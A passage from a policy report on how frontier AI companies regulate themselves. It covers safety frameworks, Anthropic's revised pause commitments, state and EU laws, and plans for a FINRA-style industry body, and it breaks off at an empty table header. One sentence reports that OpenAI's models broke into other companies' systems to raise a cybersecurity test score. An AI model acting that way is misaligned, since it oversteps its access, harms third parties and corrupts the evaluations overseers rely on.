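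The scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero, so the 17% probably understates how secure the companies were. Even so, most of them gave the public no way to check one of their main promises.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts 20 signatories and places the Seoul commitments among the two lightest of the nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals it compares. The companies also have a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, which helps its members coordinate on risk. Every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it in April 2026, but membership is voluntary and the forum has no statutory authority, according to Thomas (2026), *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

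xAI did sign the White House accord of September 2026, as did Meta and Nvidia. That document is one page long. It asks for four levels of checks, among them assessment by outsiders and independent oversight at board level, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

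### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's early policies promised that the company would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. This was the clearest promise any of these companies had made. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was well short of the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were ready.

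On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy and dropped the unconditional promise. Thomas quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. The company says this could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused.

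The argument is coherent, but almost any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals could use it as an excuse, and most companies probably believe that. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before facing the choice the promise was meant to settle.

Three conditional commitments replaced it. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which in Anthropic's policy means models that can automate AI research.

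| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it does |
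| There is strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Nothing in the table requires Anthropic to wait if a careless competitor is only a few months behind. That is the most likely case. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

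The second commitment is less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. Suppose four rivals are close to such a model and each independently has a 70% chance of being able to show strong safety measures. The chance that all four can is 24%. One secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply.

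Thomas thinks the market left Anthropic no choice in its February decision, which he treats as proof that competition defeats voluntary safety rules. He adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on testing before release. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the new risk reports, although they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, GovAI would rather a company be honest about what it can do than make promises it would later break.

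GovAI is right that a promise nobody expects the company to keep is worth little. But a firm promise also gives people in the company who want to delay a model a text to point to, much as nursing directors used inspectors' demands to get money from head office. Under the new policy, they have to show instead that one of the exceptions applies.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. Some changes made it stricter, such as one in April that gave the trust the power to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. But the July amendment clarified the threshold for automated research in a way that makes it harder to reach. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would stay the same, so Anthropic would not count this as the "dramatic acceleration" that triggers the threshold.

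Anthropic published the change and gave a technical reason for it. It said it wants the threshold to mark the point at which AI improves itself faster and faster. But the same threshold also determines when two of the conditional commitments apply and when an outside review can become compulsory. The board must approve any amendment after consulting the trust, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

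### The delay that no law required

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted higher standards of security and alignment before starting, and no incident had prompted the decision.

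No statute required the delay. The conditional commitments didn't require it either, because Anthropic had not announced that it met their conditions. The case therefore counts against Thomas's claim that competition leaves a company no choice. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead.

The delay probably had a much smaller effect on everyone else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Other companies also keep working while one waits, so a company can make a real sacrifice and still change little if its competitors do not follow.

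Anthropic also chose the length of the delay, the standard it had to reach and the timing of the announcement. It could have shortened the delay without breaking a promise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found a nonprofit on AI standards, had made this objection to earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

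OpenAI's pause that summer was less voluntary. Its models had broken into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training. Responsible Care's members likewise did better at preventing accidents in their own plants than at cutting pollution.

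In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation on risk assessment, auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development. He did not present the delay as a substitute for law. Anthropic has already begun working with outside evaluators who have similar access to employees. They could notice a broken promise much earlier than readers of public reports, although Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

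### What the American laws enforce

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law does not specify how safe a model must be or which safeguards a company has to use, so the state mostly enforces the company's own promises.

California's law is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation, except that no public authority ratifies the firms' rules. A company that writes a weak framework can therefore comply with the law by following it.

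A company can also rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The inequality in the first section covers only a firm's choice between complying with a rule and refusing, but rewriting the rule is much cheaper than either. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it.

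The companies have also begun to separate their voluntary policies from the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, the state may be unable to enforce the most ambitious promises directly. A company could still face enforcement action for lying about them, as the payment company Dwolla did when it falsely claimed to meet the card industry's security standard.

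New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies less time to report an incident. The comparison below draws on the legal texts, CSIS and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
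| Largest fine | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

Both state laws apply their main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500m, so a $1m fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. The reporting deadlines may matter more, because an official who hears about an incident within three days can ask questions while the evidence is fresh. However, American laws on frontier AI define catastrophic risk as harm starting at roughly 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a company can make many serious mistakes without coming near that level.

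Outside audits were one of the most disputed parts of these laws. CSIS reports that an early version of the RAISE Act required them, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its law, SB 315, under which large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits could reveal that a company is ignoring its framework, which under the other two state laws would take a whistleblower or an investigation. As with payment card security, auditors may depend on the firms that pay them, and controls may lapse between audits. An auditor that checks only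 whether a company followed its own rules will also learn little about whether the rules were good.

### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as reaching the High level in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

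OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law. It is unclear whether California's attorney general has acted on the complaint.

The dispute shows a weakness in enforcing a framework that the company wrote itself. A court would have to decide what OpenAI meant by its own sentence, and OpenAI could clarify that sentence in its own favour before the next release. But SB 53 made the complaint more than an accusation of hypocrisy, because OpenAI had to defend its reading of the framework as a legal position.

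### Europe's outside standard

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can sign the voluntary European code of practice and use it to show that they meet this duty, or they can show it in some other way. The code is a little like the British advertising code, in that companies that reject it are still subject to the law.

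Signatories write their own frameworks, as developers do in California, but here the Commission can judge the result against the Act. A developer cannot defend itself just by showing that it followed a framework too weak to control the risks. The code also requires outside evaluators in many cases, although CSIS notes that the Act itself does not mandate them.

The European rules also cover more models and more kinds of harm. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025), while California's threshold is ten times higher. According to CSIS, the EU also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American laws mostly leave out.

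Belgium's unenforced ban on loot boxes shows that a law can't be judged by its text alone. To enforce its rules, the Commission needs staff who can recognise a weak safety argument even when the developer understands the model far better than they do. The Commission has had the power to fine for only a few months, so companies have hardly any record from which to estimate the chance of a penalty.

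### Washington and the state laws

Federal law could still override state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal money for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would replace state AI laws, according to CSIS.

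An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to block it. New York had opened registration for developers by November 2026, which suggests that neither had blocked its law by then. The threat could still influence state legislators who are considering stricter rules. CSIS finds that the most burdensome proposals, such as a compulsory "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model, failed even before this threat, while states passed laws requiring roughly what the companies already did.

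The federal government's safety checks are mostly voluntary. Five developers have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examine models before release. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the White House considered requiring companies to prove that such models were safe. Its June order only invited companies to share models early.

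Yet on June 12 the government used export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for people who were not US citizens. This intervention was far heavier than any fine in the state laws, and it shows that Washington can already act quickly against a frontier developer. But export controls exist to protect national security, and they do not require officials to act when a company breaks its safety framework. A company cannot predict which failures would lead to such an order, so the possibility of one gives it little guidance on what to do.

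### Whether a broken promise is evidence of negligence

Someone harmed by an AI system might not need any of these laws. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry weight in such cases, because American courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was customary.

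Their example is a case from 1932 about tugboats that had no working radio receivers. The owner could point out that other tugs generally had none either. The court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that the tugs had lost. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

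**B < P × L**

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard that costs $20m and would have lowered the chance of a $5bn accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $50m, so leaving it out is negligent even if no competitor uses it. A published standard can help a claimant prove that the company knew about the safeguard and could afford it. Kierans and colleagues are thinking of documents like the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. A rival's safety framework, or the company's own, could serve the same purpose.

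This gives frameworks some force even without a regulator, but it may also encourage companies to promise less. A lawyer reviewing a draft would prefer "public goals" to "commitments", and Anthropic now describes the targets in its safety roadmap as goals and "not hard commitments". The tugboat case limits what a company can gain from cautious wording, because a court can find a precaution reasonable even if the company never promised to take it.

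Proving what caused the harm may be harder. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer can argue that the criminal would have succeeded with another company's model. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear plant operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate, and suggest that AI companies should bear similar responsibility. Courts may not adopt their proposal.

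Thomas has a more basic objection. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and the worst harms may be irreversible. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion in damage, it could compensate its victims for at most a tenth of their losses. Its owners therefore have a financial reason to worry about only a tenth of that damage.

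## The brokerage regulator FINRA and the plans to copy it for frontier AI

A damages claim comes only after the harm, and state laws mostly enforce promises that AI companies wrote themselves. In 2026 several people in industry and government proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a supervised self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the law makes membership compulsory and a public agency, here the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can approve or overturn its rules and penalties. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body that borrowed from FINRA but would have no public agency supervising it.

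### Rules that brokers cannot walk away from

A firm that trades securities for the American public must register with the SEC and, with few exceptions, join FINRA. Members' fees pay for most of FINRA's work. Its staff draft rules, inspect firms and bring disciplinary cases. New rules generally need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing ones, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

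If a firm contests a charge, a FINRA hearing officer and two panellists, usually from the industry, decide the case. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA can fine or suspend a firm, expel it, or bar an individual from working for any member. A barred broker cannot move to a competitor, because competitors are members too.

A broker that leaves FINRA has to stop serving the public, whereas Northern & Shell saved money by leaving the British press body and kept selling newspapers. FINRA's own sanction (s in the inequality c > s + rF) can therefore exceed the cost of complying (c) before any regulator acts. Its fines can also be large. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, about 6% of the company's revenue for the previous year.

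These powers have not kept repeat offenders out of the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) followed American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct, about a third of whom were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. There is no comparable group of brokers outside FINRA, so the figures do not show how much worse misconduct would be without it.

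### The shotgun behind the door

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the stock market crash, but the agency was too small to inspect the thousands of dealers who traded outside the exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations under the SEC's supervision, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one the next year. Membership was voluntary, but members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so dealers had a strong commercial reason to join. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, and the NASD became FINRA in 2007 when it took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of member firms.

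William Douglas, who chaired the SEC from 1937 to 1939, wanted the exchanges to take the lead in regulating themselves. He said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", and hope never to need it. In 1938 Richard Whitney, a former president of the New York Stock Exchange, was exposed as an embezzler. Douglas used the scandal to push the exchange to reorganise, with a salaried president and representatives of the public on its board.

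Douglas's idea resembles the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed half a century later, but his shotgun is a single, severe sanction. FINRA adds the milder penalties below it.

### Two failures

In the early 1990s the NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it, and kept the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks. If dealers use no odd eighths, every quote is a multiple of a quarter, and the smallest possible spread is 25 cents instead of 12.5. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes then lost at least $250 instead of $125.

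Newspapers reported the findings in late May 1994. Dealers in Intel, Microsoft and other large stocks started using odd eighths almost immediately, and spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. The NASD's rules had not changed, so the most likely causes are bad publicity and fear of lawsuits.

The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 dealers, who settled in July 1996. The next month the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the market and found that dealers had too much influence over its disciplinary work. The NASD moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its main boards and agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

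Competition among the dealers did not expose their conduct, because they all gained from wide spreads. The SEC found that dealers had harassed those who offered customers a better price. An AI body could expect rivals to report one another, as they do at the National Advertising Division, only when breaking a rule gives one company an advantage over the others.

Outside directors did not prevent the next failure, a fraud run by Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq. He paid old investors with new investors' money. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of it fictitious. His brokerage belonged to FINRA, which inspected it regularly, but he ran the fraud through an investment advice business, over which FINRA had no general authority. The SEC did have authority over that business, but its inspector general later found that the agency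 had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and had never uncovered the scheme.

FINRA set up an office to detect fraud, and the SEC required surprise checks by accountants on many advisers that hold clients' assets. Congress considered putting advisers under an industry body but never did. The gap in FINRA's authority matters for AI because a body that tests only the models companies sell would miss the ones they keep for internal use. The SEC's part in the failure is harder to fix through institutional design, since the SEC had both the authority and the warnings.

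### From Thomas's proposal to the Treasury plan

Mark Thomas argues that competition defeats voluntary safety rules, and in April 2026 he proposed a federally supervised AI body similar to FINRA. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published ideas for federal rules in June, and Google's proposal adopted the FINRA structure.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed his own AI standards body on July 14 (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). Developers would at first submit their strongest models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and submission would later become compulsory. He wanted industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need world-class staff and enough computing power to run large tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*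 (2026).

The voluntary stage would be the weak part of his plan. A developer that skipped the test could release its model up to 30 days sooner, which is a third of a three-month lead. The delay would fall on careful companies, and the body would learn least about the careless ones.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. Thomas thinks the SEC is a doubtful choice because it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, although it has unmatched experience supervising industry bodies. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models.

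The government had a practical reason to want a permanent system. In June it had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and it lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas says neither side thought this approach was working.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled. Stan reports that it lacked support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, also blames public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic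 to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the companies were in talks before September 12, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

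SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also accredit independent auditors and decide how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to add to CAISI's tests because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up, but they had not settled how the two would divide the work.

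The group had also not decided who would belong. 李 reports that the group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write its own test for which models count as "frontier".

Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. It had not yet approached everyone on its list. An outsider like Rice could make SAFA more credible, but her influence would depend on whether the companies could fire her and whether she could publish findings they disliked.

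The three companies do not appear to have announced SAFA's launch, members, board or sanctions by early December. The table compares the September plan with FINRA and with the design Thomas published in July.

| | FINRA | Thomas's design for AI | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers that serve the public | Compulsory for American developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations | Undecided |
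| Public supervisor | SEC | An agency built around CAISI | None |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent members outnumber industry members by two or three | Undecided |
| Money | Mostly members' fees | A charge on companies that supply computing power | Not announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, expulsions and bars | Extra tests or monitoring from the body, large fines and suspensions of models from the supervisor | Not announced |
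| Appeals | SEC, then federal court | Supervisor, then federal court | Not announced |

Without a supervisor, a company's decision whether to comply depends almost entirely on what SAFA itself can do. Suppose a member would lose $500m by delaying a model for a month to finish SAFA's tests. If SAFA can only criticise the company, the delay makes financial sense only if the criticism would cost it more than $500m in lost customers, staff or political goodwill. A member could face a deception case for falsely claiming to follow SAFA's standards, but not for openly refusing to follow them.

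Accrediting auditors may be SAFA's most useful task. If AI companies pay their own auditors, as merchants pay payment card assessors, SAFA could withdraw accreditation from lenient auditors. But the auditors' biggest clients would also run the accrediting body, so SAFA would need to protect auditors who report problems.

Some opponents wanted less oversight. Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible", and President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as hoaxes. Others wanted more than the companies were offering. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough, according to Stan, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety body, warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations without solving the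 problem.

The White House accord of September 29 did not settle SAFA's role. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Basu describes the accord as Washington adopting self-regulation in response to a series of AI safety failures.

### Amodei's outline of a law

Anthropic is helping to plan SAFA, but Amodei has warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In June Anthropic had proposed compulsory safety rules, with penalties that would be tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). If the penalty were 1%, a company with revenue of $50bn would owe $500m, 500 times the maximum for a first violation under New York's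 or California's AI law.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI abilities were growing faster than companies could manage the risks. The law Amodei outlined in November would include risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

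SAFA could organise the audits and evaluators by agreement, but it would struggle to enforce the waiting period. A company that ignored the wait would gain two or three months on its competitors at the stage when Amodei thinks speed is most dangerous. A statutory wait would apply to every company subject to the law, so none of them would fall behind the others by complying. The law would not bind developers in China, which is one reason Amodei also wants international coordination.

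Amodei does think voluntary action can spread through the market. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But it works best for practices that job candidates can see, and his evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from the comparison.

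His outline was received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported that President Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill on AI. President Trump could still veto one, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. The threat of legislation that backs SAFA is therefore stronger than it was in September, but a company could reasonably expect no federal AI law before 2029.

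### Antitrust

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

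The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and executives who separately say they would welcome a slowdown have not necessarily made one. SAFA's members would be more exposed, since the body exists so that competitors can agree on rules. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared standard against the harm to competition. A common way to report incidents should be easy to defend, but an agreement to delay new models for 90 days would be much riskier because it would directly limit what customers could buy.

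A body's procedures also affect whether its members are exposed to antitrust claims. In the 1980s, American steel companies recruited people to join a fire safety association and vote against letting builders use plastic pipes for electrical wiring. A manufacturer of plastic pipes sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the association's private standard-setting did not shield the steel companies from antitrust law. Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose chief executive has accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel", could bring a similar claim if SAFA's members wrote rules to keep smaller competitors out.

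A supervised body has more protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power over them. The Nasdaq dealers could not use that defence for a secret practice that the SEC had never approved. Thomas wants a statute to exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. He suggests that, until one passes, the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with its own antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

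### The constitutional challenge to FINRA

Public supervision brings a different legal problem. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control of how the body uses it. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law authorizing horse racing's self-regulatory body because the supervising agency could not change the body's rules. Congress gave the agency that power within weeks, and a different appeals court then upheld the law.

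Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, has used the doctrine against FINRA. A FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion in 2022, and while Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of violating an order to stop the conduct at issue. FINRA then began a faster procedure that could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. An expelled broker may go out of business at once, so a later win before the SEC could be worthless. Alpine sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that FINRA could not expel it until the SEC had reviewed the case or the deadline for seeking review had passed.

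The ruling was preliminary and narrow. The court did not stop FINRA from holding its hearing, and it left the broader claims, including one about how FINRA appoints its hearing officers, to the trial court. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. Later that month, it rejected a claim that the Federal Communications Commission had unconstitutionally delegated government power to a private company that helps run a federal telephone subsidy, because the commission kept the final say.

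These decisions don't rule out a supervised AI body, but it would probably have to wait for its supervisor before shutting down a member. Thomas allows for this by leaving the heaviest sanctions to the supervisor. SAFA would largely avoid the constitutional problem, since its members would join by contract and it would exercise no government power. But for the same reason, it could not bind a company that refused to join.

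The courts have also made supervisors less independent. Thomas points out that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. He hopes that a nonprofit board outside the president's control can provide the missing independence. The board might prevent a president from dictating the rules, but it could not make a reluctant supervisor use its own powers, a choice the president now controls.

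### Capture and the cost to smaller companies

Thomas relies mainly on a board with more independent members than industry members to prevent capture. FINRA's 12 public governors can outvote its 10 industry governors if they stay united, but the industry governors need to win over only two public governors for a majority. How the independent members are chosen, and by whom, therefore matters as much as how many there are.

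Under Thomas's plan, a new independent governor would need support from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. He expects this to select people the industry respects. It would also let five of ten industry governors block any candidate they considered too strict. The supervisor could veto the board's choice but could not appoint someone the industry had rejected. A public authority might instead appoint a few governors directly, but this would give politicians more influence.

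He adds two other checks. The supervisor could order the body to propose a rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the proposal was inadequate. It could also enforce the rules directly against members and punish the body for neglecting its duties. These powers would have been more useful against the Nasdaq dealers than a few extra outside directors, because the NASD's staff would have known that someone else could take the case. But the powers depend on the supervisor noticing the problem, which the SEC failed to do with Madoff.

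Cohere objects to who would write the rules, not to the idea that AI needs them. Thomas replies that only a handful of models pass his membership threshold, and that taking part costs little compared with training one. SAFA's reported plan would let the large companies set the threshold. Thomas wants the supervisor to set it, because the companies would set it to suit themselves.

His funding plan spreads the cost more widely. Companies that supply computing power would pay a charge and pass it on to their customers. If suppliers sold $50bn of computing a year and paid 0.2%, the body would receive $100m. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1m a year, so half of the $100m would pay for 50 engineers. The charge would also make the body less dependent on its three or four largest members, any of which could otherwise threaten to withhold fees.

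Companies that only deploy open models would fare worse under the plan. They would have to follow the supervisor's rules without a vote in the industry body, and a company deploying a foreign open model might have to pay for safety tests because the developer has no reason to. Thomas proposes a public register of models that have already passed, so that companies would not have to repeat the tests. Reserved board seats would help small developers more directly. FINRA reserves three industry seats for small firms, the same number as for large ones.

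### Whether an industry body should replace public rules

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that self-regulation must not replace public rules. FINRA's example doesn't fully answer this objection, because FINRA's authority rests on securities laws that Congress wrote and that the SEC and the courts can enforce without it. A similar body for AI would need a statute specifying which risks companies have to control. Otherwise the agency overseeing it would have no standard for rejecting a weak rule.

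Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding, faster rule-making and high salaries. He thinks Congress won't, because it has never given an agency that combination but has repeatedly created industry bodies with it. This is a good argument for letting a supervised body do the technical work. It does not support SAFA as reported, which would have industry staff and funding like FINRA's but no statutory backing.

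SAFA's supporters can reply that Congress has passed nothing, and that common tests and incident reports would be useful in the meantime. Those tests and reports might also make a later law easier to write. Thomas suggests that the government could start by buying AI only from companies that meet standards approved by CAISI, which would give companies a commercial reason to meet them before any statute passed. But Congress might treat SAFA's existence as a reason to do nothing, much as the video game industry used its good survey results to argue against California's law. The companies could reduce that risk by supporting a bill with a public supervisor while they build SAFA, and by stating in SAFA's founding documents that it will submit to one.

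## When referral, outside members and sanctions made a difference

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no track record yet, but ten older bodies and codes do. The table lists what backed each one, which mechanisms it had, and the best available evidence of its effect.

| Body or code | What stood behind it | Who could refer a firm to whom | Outside members | Strongest sanction and its use | Best measure of effect | Quality of that evidence |
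|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
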